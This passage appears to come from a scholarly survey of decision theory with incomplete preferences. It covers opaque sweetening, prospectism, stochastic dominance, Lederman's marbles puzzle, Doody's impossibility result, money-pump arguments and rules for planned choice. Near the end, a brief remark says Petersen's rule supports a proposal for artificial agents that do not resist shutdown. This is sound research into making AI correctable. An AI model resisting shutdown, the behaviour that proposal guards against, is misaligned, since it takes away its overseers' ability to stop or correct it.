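The person vastly prefers a casual voucher with a suit to anything that includes the suit-shop voucher, because they would then have clothes for both home and work, so they should take the left-hand box. But both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right-hand box is certain to contain a dollar, so counting reasons item by item wrongly supports taking the right-hand box. The example depends on a suit being worth more alongside casual clothes. It is a weaker objection to Hare's argument about the holidays, because $20 is worth about the same with either holiday.

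Bales and colleagues challenge the second reason by replacing the coin with a die. Suppose the larger box holds A+ if the die shows six and B+ otherwise, and the regular box holds the other holiday. In the matching one-box game, you must still take the money. But prospectism now permits taking either box, because the regular box is more likely to hold the skiing holiday and some completions value skiing much more highly. They see this as a mismatch between prospectism and the intuition that was meant to support it.

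A prospectist can answer that the uneven odds provide a new reason to take the regular box. As Bales and colleagues suggest, the odds need not be perfectly even either. Suppose you would choose either holiday with an extra $1,000 over the other holiday alone, and you value each dollar equally. Then the holidays differ in value by at most $1,000 on every completion, and prospectism requires the larger box whenever its chance of holding A+ is between 49 and 51 per cent.

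The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2014 that the purpose of a decision theory is to help agents with limited information achieve what they value. If you know that neither box is actually more valuable than the other, a rule against choosing one of them goes beyond that purpose. She criticized theories with such rules for an "expected-value fetish".

### Pay or roll

In an earlier paper, *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019), Doody doubts that every conception of rationality must accept Schoenfield's principle. He points to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if it predicted that you would leave behind a second box containing a thousand. Taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the predictor did. Evidential decision theory, a version of expected utility theory, nevertheless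 recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Doody himself rejects evidential decision theory, and uses it only to show that not all theories of rationality share Schoenfield's principle.

Doody also gives prospectists a way to defend taking the larger box. A person can explain that choice by mentioning the extra money, but cannot explain preferring the regular box, because everything good that the regular box might contain might also be in the larger one.

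This defence fails in a variant he calls Pay or Roll. You can either pay $2.50 to get the larger box or roll a die. If you roll a 1, you get the regular box. Otherwise, you get the larger box with its full $20.

| | Heads, die shows 1 | Heads, die shows 2–6 | Tails, die shows 1 | Tails, die shows 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | B + $17.50 |
| Roll | B | A + $20 | A | B + $20 |

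Rolling never gives a worse result than paying, and five times out of six it gives a better one. But prospectism requires you to pay. Both options give an even chance of each holiday, and rolling adds only $16.67 on average. This time, someone who chooses the competitive option can explain their choice by saying that they will probably get something they prefer and cannot get something worse.

Prospectists have to say that the money outweighs this reason. Doody replies that, under prospectism, such a reason could never affect a choice, and so is not a reason at all. Suppose you could instead take the regular box with a separate five-in-six chance of $20. Neither this option nor rolling can turn out worse than paying, but only rolling can turn out better. Prospectism still treats the two alike, because they have the same outcomes and probabilities.

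Standard theory also gives no separate weight to the chance that an option turns out better than the alternative. With three equally likely states, a gamble that pays 3, 2 and 1 has the same expected value as one that pays 2, 1 and 3, although the first is better in two of the three states. Doody's case is stronger because rolling is never worse than paying. With complete preferences, an option that is never worse and sometimes better is always the right choice.

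Requiring that choice would be too strong when some outcomes are unranked. Bales and colleagues propose a principle, Strong Competitiveness, that forbids uncompetitive actions whenever a competitive one is available. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) show in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that the corresponding principle for preferences can lead to a cycle. Suppose the following three states are equally likely.

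| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in state 1, and the two cannot be compared in the other states. In the same way, gamble 2 beats gamble 3 in state 2, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1 in state 3. An agent who had to prefer the winner of each pair would prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Doody therefore argues only that an agent may choose an option that is never worse and sometimes better.

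A compromise would require the larger box in Hare's case but permit rolling in Doody's. Doody finds that this has a strange result: adding a less valuable item to the regular box can make it permissible to take, when adding a more valuable one would not. Suppose you can add either a dollar or a lottery ticket to the regular box, and you would rather have the dollar. If you add the dollar, the regular box still never beats the larger one, so you must take the larger one. But adding the ticket instead gives the regular box a tiny chance of being much better, so you may take the regular box.

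### Stochastic dominance

*Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (Bader 2017) defends the larger box without using expected utility. On the usual definition, one gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome, it gives a higher chance.

| Chance of something at least as good as: | A | B | A+ | B+ |
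|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Regular box | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The larger box therefore dominates the regular one. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman accepts Bader's view that this answers Schoenfield's charge, since someone can prefer the larger box without caring about expected value.

Lederman adds, citing work by Russell, that the usual definition goes wrong when some outcomes are unranked. For example, one coin toss might result in either winning both holidays or losing your home, and another in winning either A or B. Both tosses give a 50 per cent chance of something at least as good as A, and the same chance of something at least as good as B. Only the first gives any chance of both holidays, so it dominates the second by the usual definition, even though it carries a 50 per cent chance of losing your home.

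A corrected definition splits each gamble into separate chances and pairs each chance in one gamble with an equal chance in the other. The first gamble dominates only if its outcome is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. The disastrous gamble no longer dominates, because the loss of your home would have to be paired with A or B, which are both better. The larger box does dominate, because A+ can be paired with A and B+ with B.

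#### Replies to the case for the regular box

Francis and Gustafsson also defend the larger box. They argue against a version of Competitiveness for preferences, which they call Statewise Maximality. Under this principle, if in every state you may rationally lack a preference for one gamble's outcome over another's, you may rationally lack a preference for the first gamble over the second.

They first reject the argument that you may defer to your informed self. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. Your informed self will not be indifferent between them, but you should be indifferent now. Similarly, if you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, your informed self will prefer one of the bets to not betting, yet not betting may be the only rational choice. Someone who appeals to deference must explain why you may copy your informed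 self's lack of a preference when you should not copy these other attitudes.

They also reject the argument that a gamble can be preferable only if it leads to an outcome you prefer. Suppose A is a career in law, which pays better, and B is a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling. If the larger box adds a dollar to the salary, both boxes offer the same expected fulfilment, but the larger box offers more money. Pay and fulfilment are what make the outcomes worth having, so someone who cares only about outcomes still has a reason to take the larger box.

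#### The argument from the sure-thing principle

Francis and Gustafsson then argue directly that swapping the contents of the boxes makes no difference. They use the sure-thing principle, which says that if two gambles have the same outcome in some states, you should compare them by their outcomes in the other states. Let C be an outcome worse than both A and B in every way you care about, such as a week of illness at home, and suppose there are three equally likely states.

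| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | C | B | A |
| Gamble 3 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 4 | B | A | C |

1. When a fair coin decides between a holiday and the illness, you should not mind which side of the coin brings which. Gambles 1 and 2 differ only by a swap of A and C between two equally likely states, so by the sure-thing principle they are equally good.
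2. Gambles 2 and 3 differ only by a swap of B and C, and gambles 3 and 4 only by a swap of A and C. By transitivity, gambles 1 and 4 are equally good.
3. Gambles 1 and 4 both give C in state 3. Ignoring that state, "A in state 1 and B in state 2" is as good as "B in state 1 and A in state 2".
4. The regular box is therefore as good as a box that holds A on heads and B on tails. The larger box is better than that in both states, so it is better than the regular box.

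Anyone who keeps Statewise Maximality must reject the sure-thing principle, transitivity or the claim in step 1. Transitivity may be the most natural to reject, because every swap in the chain involves outcomes that you can rank, while comparing gambles 1 and 4 involves unranked outcomes in two states. But rejecting it has a serious drawback, since each gamble in a series could be exactly as good as the one before it and yet the first and last might not be equally good. The sweetening test would also become unreliable, because it depends on transitivity.

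### Lederman's marbles and matchsticks

Lederman describes a puzzle that, unlike Hare's, does not depend on which prize occurs in which state. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. Each extra marble is worth as much to her as the last one, and the same is true of matchsticks. She neither likes nor dislikes risk. She leaves many exchanges of one for the other unranked. Let (4, −2) mean that she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles. Mira has no preference between (4, −2) and what she has now, (0, 0), or between (−2, 4) and (0, 0).

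In what Lederman calls the Hard Game, a coin toss gives her (4, −2) or (−2, 4). On average, she gains one matchstick and one marble, which suggests that she should want to play. But neither prize is one she prefers to what she has. Lederman at first finds it easy to reject the appeal to averages, because an average does not show that Mira will gain one thing only by losing the other. The difficulty is that three more modest principles conflict:

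- **Unidimensional Expectations.** If all of a game's prizes have the same number of marbles, or all have the same number of matchsticks, Mira should find the game exactly as good as its average prize.
- **Independence.** As in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, mixing two games with the same third game does not change how they compare.
- **Negative Dominance.** If Mira prefers one game to another, she must prefer at least one prize in the first to at least one prize in the second.

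The proof compares the Hard Game with two games that use a fair four-sided die.

| Game | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die Roll | (4, 0) | (−4, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, −4) |
| Improved Die Roll | (4, 0) | (−4, 4) | (0, 4) | (4, −4) |

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks averages (0, 0), so it is as good as what Mira has. The same is true of four marbles.
2. The Die Roll is an even mixture of these two games. By Independence, it too is as good as what she has.
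3. The Improved Die Roll adds four marbles to the second prize and four matchsticks to the fourth. It is better than the Die Roll, so it is better than what she has.
4. The second and third prizes in the Improved Die Roll both include four extra marbles and average (−2, 4). The first and fourth both include four extra matchsticks and average (4, −2). By Independence, the Improved Die Roll is as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the Hard Game.

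Mira should therefore prefer the Hard Game to what she has, although she prefers neither of its prizes. This violates Negative Dominance.

The same conflict arises for theories of what makes a life go well. If the prizes are achievement and happiness instead of matchsticks and marbles, a gamble between two lives can be better than a third life even though neither of the two is better than the third.

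#### How the puzzle differs from Hare's

In Hare's case, the larger box can contain A+, which you prefer to A, a prize the regular box can contain. Negative Dominance therefore allows you to prefer the larger box. Some arguments for the larger box rely on swapping outcomes between states until each of its prizes is paired with a worse one. Swapping can't do this in the Hard Game, because Mira prefers neither prize to what she has. Accepting stochastic dominance and taking the larger box thus doesn't settle whether Mira should play.

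Competitiveness does settle the question, because it permits Mira to keep what she has. But it creates a problem in a simpler choice between two games.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Only matchsticks | (−4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Only marbles | (0, −2) | (0, 4) |

On average, Mira gains nothing from the matchstick game and one marble from the marble game, so by Unidimensional Expectations she should prefer the marble game. But compared with the matchstick game, the marble game leaves her with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles on heads, and four fewer matchsticks and four more marbles on tails. Lederman thinks she could plausibly lack a preference for the marble game's result whether the coin lands heads or tails, so Competitiveness would permit either game.

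Deferentialism has an even stranger result. Mira can play a game in which she gains a hundred matchsticks if a coin lands heads and loses one if it lands tails. If she may use a different completion in each state, she can value a matchstick at 0.001 on heads and 0.999 on tails. The game then has a value of about −0.45, so she may refuse it, even though it involves only matchsticks, which she values equally and always wants more of.

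#### Ways out of the puzzle

Mira could reject Negative Dominance. She can then use a set of utility functions and prefer the Hard Game because it has a higher expected utility under every function in the set. But she gives up the idea that a preference for a gamble must come from a preference for one of its prizes. Lederman finds this loss surprising. If Mira can't choose between keeping what she has and either exchange, it seems odd that offering a coin toss between the two exchanges should let her choose.

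Francis and Gustafsson do not find it odd. They imagine a job that offers either $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both pay and holiday linearly could reasonably prefer the first offer to the gamble, even if they don't prefer it to getting either of the other packages for certain. The first offer has more pay and more holiday than the gamble does on average, which explains the preference without any preference between whole packages. This answer is persuasive if the agent cares about the separate features. It is less persuasive if the agent cares about how the features combine, but such an agent would also have less reason to accept Unidimensional Expectations.

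Levi's V-admissibility would remove some of the oddness. If Mira were offered both exchanges and could also keep what she has, she would have to make one of the exchanges, because keeping what she has is not best under any single function. Lederman objects that she may keep what she has when offered either exchange alone, so she should be allowed to keep it when offered both.

Mira could instead reject Independence. Lederman shows that Negative Dominance is compatible with stochastic dominance and with a principle stronger than Unidimensional Expectations. Under the stronger principle, a game is as good as its average whenever the agent can rank all of its prizes against each other. Mira would then value a coin toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) at its average, (1, 1), but she would not have to prefer the Hard Game. She would have to reject step 2 or step 4 of the proof. Most plausibly, she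 would deny that the Improved Die Roll is as good as the Hard Game, even though each half of the Improved Die Roll is as good as the matching prize in the Hard Game. Many theorists reject Independence to allow for aversion to risk, but Mira is neutral about risk, so their reason does not explain why she should violate it.

Rejecting Unidimensional Expectations looks less promising. It would mean Mira cannot rationally be neutral about risk while valuing marbles and matchsticks linearly. Lederman knows of no plausible theory that forbids this, and more general versions of the proof need much weaker assumptions.

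The most drastic response is to reject the puzzle's starting point and say that rational preferences must be complete. Lederman thinks the puzzle gives some support to this view, but not strong support. If neither of two lives is better than the other and they are not equally good, it is unclear why anyone should have to rank them. Difficulty in ranking gambles may also be weak evidence about how their outcomes compare, just as people can disagree about what a bet is worth without doubting which pile of banknotes is larger.

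### Doody's impossibility result

Hare's case already shows that four conditions are incompatible for an agent with gaps in their preferences:

- Swapping a gamble's outcomes between equally likely states leaves it equally good.
- A gamble that is better in every state is better overall.
- Anything better than one of two equally good gambles is better than the other.
- You need not prefer one gamble to another if it is better in no state.

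Doody thinks the first and last conditions are too controversial for this result to persuade anyone. People who accept the first think that only outcomes and probabilities matter, while people who accept the last think it also matters how the options would compare in the actual world. He replaces both conditions in *Hard Choices Made Harder*.

In place of the last condition, he says only that you need not prefer a first option to a second if the second is never worse and is more than 50 per cent likely to be better. This condition applies to the die roll in Pay or Roll but not to Hare's regular box.

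In place of the first, he proposes Orthogonal Equipoise, which applies when, in every state, one option's outcome is better than the other's or the two are equally good. If the probability-weighted advantages of each option balance under every completion, the options are equally good. Suppose you own the regular box but have not opened it, and someone offers you either a dollar or a lottery ticket that you value at exactly a dollar. You should be indifferent between the dollar and the ticket, whatever is in the box.

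Together with transitivity and dominance, these two principles lead to a contradiction. The proof puts four options in order, from best to worst.

| | Heads, die shows 1 | Heads, die shows 2–6 | Tails, die shows 1 | Tails, die shows 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | B + $17.50 |
| Regular box and $17 | B + $17 | B + $17 | A + $17 | A + $17 |
| Regular box and a gamble | B | B + $20.25 | A | A + $20.25 |
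| Roll | B | A + $20 | A | B + $20 |

1. Paying is better than the regular box with $17. To show this, Doody first proves that "A on heads, B on tails" is as good as "B on heads, A on tails". Starting from the second, move A from tails to heads, which leaves both holidays on heads and nothing on tails. You gain A in one state and lose it in an equally likely one, so the change makes no difference. Then move B from heads to tails, which makes no difference for the same reason. Paying is therefore better by 50 cents.
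2. The regular box with $17 is better than the regular box with a gamble. The gamble gives a five-in-six chance of $20.25, which is worth about $16.88 to someone who is neutral about risk.
3. The regular box with the gamble is better than rolling. If the gamble paid $20, the two would differ only by a swap of holidays when the die shows 2–6, and by the argument in step 1 they would be equally good. The extra 25 cents makes the gamble better.
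4. By transitivity, you must prefer paying to rolling. But rolling is never worse than paying and is five times out of six better, so you need not prefer paying.

Prospectists can accept steps 1 to 3 and keep the preference for paying, but they must then explain why you should pay to avoid something that cannot turn out worse and will probably turn out better. Doody thinks that defenders of Competitiveness should instead reject transitivity, which may leave them open to a money pump. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, considers this kind of threat to prospectism.

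An agent could also reject Orthogonal Equipoise but keep stochastic dominance. Stochastic dominance supports steps 1 and 3 by itself, but not step 2, which trades a guaranteed sum for a chance of a larger one. The agent could then leave paying and rolling unranked. The drawback is that owning an unopened box could stop them from preferring $17 to a gamble worth less, even though their choice has no effect on what is in the box.

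Orthogonal Equipoise also makes it harder to save Negative Dominance by rejecting Independence. In Mira's Die Roll, each possible gain is balanced by an equally likely loss of the same thing, so by this principle the Die Roll is as good as what she has. Suppose the Hard Game uses the same die and gives (4, −2) on One and Four and (−2, 4) on Two and Three. Compared with the Hard Game, the Improved Die Roll gives Mira two more marbles on One and two fewer on Four, and two more matchsticks on Three and two fewer on Two. These differences also balance, so the Improved Die Roll is as good as the Hard Game. Since the Improved Die Roll is better than the original, Mira must again prefer the Hard Game to what she has. To keep Negative Dominance, she would have to reject Orthogonal Equipoise or transitivity as well as Independence.

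## A series of trades and choices

An agent who may take any maximal option can lose money over several choices without ever choosing an option when they prefer another available one. Bales and colleagues show this with a cycle of trades. Let A and B again be the skiing and beach holidays, and let B+ be the beach holiday with a sea view. The agent prefers B+ to B but does not rank A against either. They start with a voucher for A.

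1. They swap A for B.
2. They pay ten cents to turn B into B+.
3. They swap B+ for A.

They now hold the voucher they started with and have ten cents less. Each further round costs another ten cents.

Only the second trade is compulsory, because keeping B is not a maximal option if the sea view is worth more than ten cents to the agent. In the other two trades both options are maximal, so the agent may refuse, and a trader cannot be sure of exploiting them. By contrast, an agent with cyclic preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, must swap A for C, C for B and B for A if they consider one trade at a time, and they would pay a little for each swap. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) calls a money pump forcing if the agent must accept every step, and non-forcing if they may accept every step but could refuse at least one.

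A forcing pump counts against the preferences themselves, because anyone who acts on them will lose, while the holiday cycle counts only against being permitted to take any maximal option at every step. Bales and colleagues leave the problem open, but they point out that many theories of choice have difficulty with series of decisions, and that remedies designed for complete preferences may also work for incomplete ones.

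### From a possible loss to a forced one

Gustafsson argues that even an avoidable loss shows that the agent made a mistake. Suppose the agent can keep A or move on to a choice between B and A− (the skiing holiday for one dollar more). If they move on and take A−, they have knowingly paid a dollar for something they could have kept for free, which he considers irrational. He holds that a series of choices is irrational only if at least one choice in it is. The second choice seems blameless, since the agent does not rank A− against B and can no longer have A. The mistake must therefore be the first choice. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent does later, so they should keep A even if they would have gone on to take B.

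This precaution protects the agent from the simple money pump, but Gustafsson uses it to build a forcing money pump. Each minus sign stands for a dollar, and the agent doesn't rank any skiing option against any beach option. The agent starts with A and receives up to four offers.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Offer 4 |
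| 4 | B− | A |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4, they might take either B− or A.
- At offer 3, refusing could therefore leave them with B−, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything they prefer to B. As a precaution, they accept B.
- At offer 2, the choice is in effect between A−− and B, and they might take either.
- At offer 1, refusing could leave them with A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not lead to anything they prefer to A−. They must accept A−.

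The agent pays a dollar, although they could have kept A for free by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences are complete. He also answers the objection that finite minds cannot hold so many preferences. A calculator stores a method for working out sums rather than every sum, and a person similarly needs only a method for ranking whichever options they come to compare.

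The argument's weak point is the precaution, because an agent who knows that they would keep A at offer 4 has no need to pay a dollar to avoid that choice. Gustafsson replies that he assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do, so his argument applies even to someone who is certain of choosing well. That seems a reason to doubt the argument. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests a case in which the agent moves on from A, firmly believing that they will take B, but then takes A− instead. The agent has predicted their own behaviour wrongly, but neither choice was obviously irrational. Gustafsson objects that if the series is irrational but no single choice is, the agent never has a chance to use this fact to avoid the loss.

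A rule that took earlier choices into account could give the agent that guidance at the last choice. Gustafsson excludes such rules with what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational never depends on possibilities the agent can no longer reach. Most replies to the money pumps reject this principle.

### Remembering what one has turned down

One such reply is a rule never to choose an option worse than one already turned down. Bales and colleagues suggest that agents who look back at their past decisions may avoid money pumps, citing Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005). *There are no coherence theorems* objects to the money-pump argument that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. It argues that the argument assumes such agents will not follow a rule of this kind, and that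 this assumption is probably false.

In the holiday cycle, the agent may swap A for B, after which they pay for B+. They cannot then swap back to A with ten cents less, because that is worse than the A they gave up. In Gustafsson's pump, the rule forbids B− at offer 4, because the agent has already turned down B, and A−− at offer 2, because they have already turned down A−. At offer 1, the agent can look ahead and expect to end up with A or B if they refuse, so they have no reason to pay.

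The drawback is that two agents with the same preferences and options may have to choose differently. A newcomer choosing between B+ and A with ten cents less may take either, but someone who has just been through the first two trades must keep B+. Gustafsson would call the lost A a sunk cost, because it is gone whatever the agent does now.

The rule never makes agents with transitive preferences act against their present preferences, which weakens this objection. If the rule forbids Y because the agent turned down something better, then anything worse than Y is also worse than the option they turned down, so the rule forbids that too. No permitted option is therefore worse than a forbidden one. The rule needs an exception for bad luck, however. If the agent gives up A for B and the beach hotel then closes, leaving only A− and A−−, both are worse than A, but the agent still has to choose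 one.

A simpler rule, which requires no memory of past offers, is to keep what one has unless the alternative is better or equally good. According to Peterson, Nicolas Espinoza argues in an unpublished paper that rational agents always follow this rule. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, also regards keeping the status quo as a reasonable heuristic for agents with incommensurate options. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, points out that unchanging but incomplete preferences can explain this behaviour.

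An agent who follows this rule never starts the holiday cycle, but they can miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose they could swap A for B and then B for A+, an improved skiing holiday. The rule forbids the first swap, and planning ahead does not help because the rule would also forbid the second. *Why Not Subagents?* discusses a similar case, an agent that will not trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. Its author once saw nothing wrong with such an agent, but now holds that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy. The holiday example supports this for an agent who always keeps the status quo, but not for one who can plan and carry out both swaps.

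### Following a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen's resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if a later step goes against their preferences at the time. They would never plan to go round the holiday cycle, because keeping A is better than ending up with A and ten cents less. Acting against one's present preferences is a serious drawback, and agents with incomplete preferences can often protect themselves without doing so. Rabinowicz proposed a weaker rule in 1995, under which an agent follows an adopted plan unless they prefer to depart from it.

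Gustafsson accepts that this rule would defeat his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he doubts that it does. Suppose the agent planned to refuse every offer and keep A, and has reached offer 4. At the start, they had a reason to reject any plan that ended with B−, because they could have had B instead. That reason no longer applies because B is no longer available, and they do not prefer A to B−. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking B− at this point.

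He may be right about that moment, but the agent can avoid the loss either way. If they are someone who keeps to a plan when nothing seems better, and they know this about themselves, they can predict at offer 1 that they will keep A.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) combines planning with looking back in a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable. They may follow any of these that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen shows that an agent who follows this rule and knows what choices are coming will never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. For example, if they can keep A or move on to a choice between B and A+, they move on, because a plan that ends with A+ is better than keeping A. They may then take B or A+.

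Petersen proves similar results for plans that involve chance. If the agent re-evaluates their plans at each step, the results require that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. If the agent instead reasons backwards from the end, the results hold without this restriction. The preferences need not be transitive, as long as no chain of "at least as good as" comparisons that includes a strict preference leads back to its starting point.

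### Settling an unranked pair once

An agent could also treat their first choice between unranked options as a preference from then on. After swapping A for B, they count B as better than A. Since B+ is better than B, they must also count B+ as better than A, so they refuse the third trade.

Over time, this agent will behave more and more like someone with complete preferences, even though some of the rankings began as arbitrary picks. If they once chose skiing by tossing a coin, they would have to go skiing every time they had the same choice. Peterson quotes John Broome's remark that making a decision does not show that you had rational grounds for it. A coin toss gives the agent little reason to choose the same holiday next year.

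Plan-based rules may lead to the same result less obviously. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a commenter objects that an agent who follows Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as if they had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replies that the agent could have picked other plans. Someone who takes B from a menu of A, A+ and B might take A+ from the same menu another time, which they couldn't do if they preferred B.

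Petersen and the commenter are answering different questions. Treating an agent's preferences as complete works for predicting its next step in a plan, but not for working out what it would have been willing to accept. The difference matters because Petersen's rule is meant to support a proposal for artificial agents that do not resist being shut down. The commenter cares about what such an agent will do once it has adopted a plan. Petersen agrees that having several permissible plans is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and relies on other parts of the proposal to achieve this.

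Unforeseen choices can narrow an agent's options further. Suppose they give up A for B and then unexpectedly get the chance to swap B for A−. If they apply the rule to everything they ever could have chosen, they must keep B, even though they do not rank it against A−. Petersen shows that this narrowing has a limit when the agent's preferences are transitive and the options fall into groups, such as skiing and beach holidays, where the agent ranks every pair within a group but no pair across groups. The agent can then always choose between the best options from each group. If no new outcomes become available, unforeseen choices do not narrow the options at all.

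### Prospectism and its refinement

Prospectism permits any option that is best under some completion. Peterson shows that it allows an agent to make a series of choices that they know in advance will lead to a loss. He argues that allowing this is enough reason to reject a theory.

In the holiday example, an agent who holds A+ may swap it for B, because one completion ranks B above A+. They may then swap B for A, because another completion ranks A above B. They end up with A when they could have kept A+. Peterson calls this a weak money pump, since prospectism does not require either swap.

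No single completion supports both swaps. If the agent applied prospectism to the whole plan at the start, prospectism would forbid ending up with A, because every completion ranks A+ higher. Prospectists can therefore answer Peterson if they choose a plan and keep to it, but not if they judge each swap separately.

*Ensemble prospectism* (2017) proposes a refinement based on the set of all completions, and reports that it is immune to Peterson's pump. The paper compares the problem to a guessing game associated with David Blackwell. Someone hides two different numbers, shows you one at random and asks whether the other is larger. Thomas Cover's method is to draw a random number and guess as if it were the hidden one. If your number falls between the two, you will be right whichever one you see. Otherwise you have an even chance, so your overall odds are better than even.

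In the holiday case, A+ and A correspond to the two hidden numbers, and B corresponds to the random draw. Suppose the agent always chooses A+ over B and B over A. If B is worth more than A and less than A+, both choices are right. If B is worth more than both or less than both, one choice is right and the other is wrong. The agent also avoids Peterson's pump, because they never swap A+ for B.

The advantage in the odds matters only if one holiday will turn out to have the higher utility. An agent whose preferences have a permanent gap will never learn that B was worth more or less than A+, because there is no such fact to learn. If they chose by the odds, they would also be letting a small improvement decide between options that they still do not rank.

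Counting completions leads to the same pattern of choice, and the result can also change when we add an option that nobody would choose. Ignoring ties, there are three ways to fit B into the order of A+ and A. Two of them place A+ above B, and two place B above A. If we add B−, which is worse than B and unranked against the skiing holidays, there are six possible orders. A+ is above B in only three of them, so the count no longer favours A+ over B.

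### Several stages of complete ignorance

An agent who can rank every outcome may still be inconsistent over time if they know only which outcomes are possible. Suppose a plan leads either to 0 or to a second stage, which leads to 0 or 10. The agent uses the Hurwicz rule with equal weights, so they value a set of outcomes at the midpoint of its worst and best. If they judge the plan as a whole, the possible outcomes are 0 and 10, so the plan is worth 5. If they judge it stage by stage, the second stage is worth 5, so the first stage leads to 0 or 5 and the plan is worth 2.5. If the alternative is 4 for certain, the agent should take the plan by the first calculation and the 4 by the second.

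Probabilities would prevent the conflict. With even odds at each stage, the chance of getting 10 would be a quarter, and the plan would average 2.5 by either method. The set {0, 10} does not show that the agent must be lucky twice to get 10.

Both methods have a drawback for this agent. The stage-by-stage value depends on how many stages there are. Adding one more early stage that could end in 0 lowers it to 1.25, although the possible outcomes are still 0 and 10. Judging plans as a whole avoids this problem but can make the agent abandon their plan. Suppose chance either gives them 10 or lets them choose between a certain 4 and "0 or 10". At the start, planning to take the 4 gives {4, 10}, worth 7, and planning to gamble gives {0, 10}, worth 5. If they reach the choice, however, the gamble is worth 5 and they prefer it to the 4. If they foresee this, they would give up almost 2 at the start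 to have the gamble removed, although they could turn it down without losing anything.

Giang asks which rules always give the same value by both methods, a property he calls sequential consistency. He assumes that an agent who learns which branch they are on remains completely ignorant about what happens next. He also assumes that the ranking of sets is complete, continuous and context independent, so that it depends only on the best and worst outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 10, the consistent rules are exactly those with some fixed number a between 0 and 10 such that:

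- if every outcome is at most a, the set is worth its best outcome;
- if every outcome is at least a, the set is worth its worst outcome;
- if the outcomes lie on both sides of a, the set is worth a.

The number a is the value of "0 or 10". Consistency requires "0 or a" to be worth a as well, because a first stage could lead either to 0 or to a second stage with outcomes 0 and 10, and the possible final outcomes would still be 0 and 10. For the same reason, "a or 10" must be worth a. Any set with outcomes on both sides of a is at least as good as "0 or a" and no better than "a or 10", so it must also be worth a. Giang uses continuity to handle sets whose outcomes all lie on one side of a.

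Setting a to 0 gives the worst-case rule, and setting a to 10 gives the best-case rule. The Hurwicz rule fails for every weight strictly between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Whole plan | Stage by stage | Choice between the plan and a certain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | The 4, by either method |
| Best case | 10 | 10 | The plan, by either method |
| Giang's rule with a = 6 | 6 | 6 | The plan, by either method |
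| Hurwicz, equal weights | 5 | 2.5 | The plan if judged as a whole, otherwise the 4 |

Giang values consistency in artificial agents because it lets them break a long problem into stages and still reach the best result by following their plan. But the rules that provide it are crude. If a is 5, then {4.9, 10} and {0, 5.1} are both worth 5, although the worst and best outcomes are both far better in the first set. Giang also notes that, given continuity, the same family of rules follows from a strong independence axiom. Under this axiom, if one set is at least as good as another, it remains so when the same outcome is added to both. The rules therefore violate set dominance, as Kannai and Peleg's theorem would suggest. When a is 5, for example, {5, 10} is no better than {5}.

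Breaking the worst-case rule's ties can make it inconsistent. Suppose an agent compares worst outcomes and breaks ties by comparing best outcomes. Chance either gives them 0 or lets them choose between a certain 1 and a gamble that yields 0 or 10. Beforehand, the agent plans to gamble, because both plans have a worst outcome of 0 and gambling has the better best outcome. If they reach the choice, they will take the 1, because its worst outcome is now better than the gamble's.

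The incomplete ranking that ranks one set above another only when its best or worst outcome is better and neither is worse does not cause such reversals. If the agent prefers one way of continuing to another when they reach a choice, adding the same earlier possibilities to both cannot reverse that order. They will therefore never prefer to depart from a plan they preferred at the start. But because a certain 1 and "0 or 10" are unranked, they may still be free to depart from the plan by taking the 1, which would leave them with a worse plan overall. Rabinowicz's rule prevents this by requiring them to keep to the plan and gamble.

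## How people choose in experiments

Many rules for outcome sets use only the best and worst outcomes, and much of the theory allows agents to leave some options unranked. Experiments with real money can show whether people do either.

### Choosing between sets of prizes

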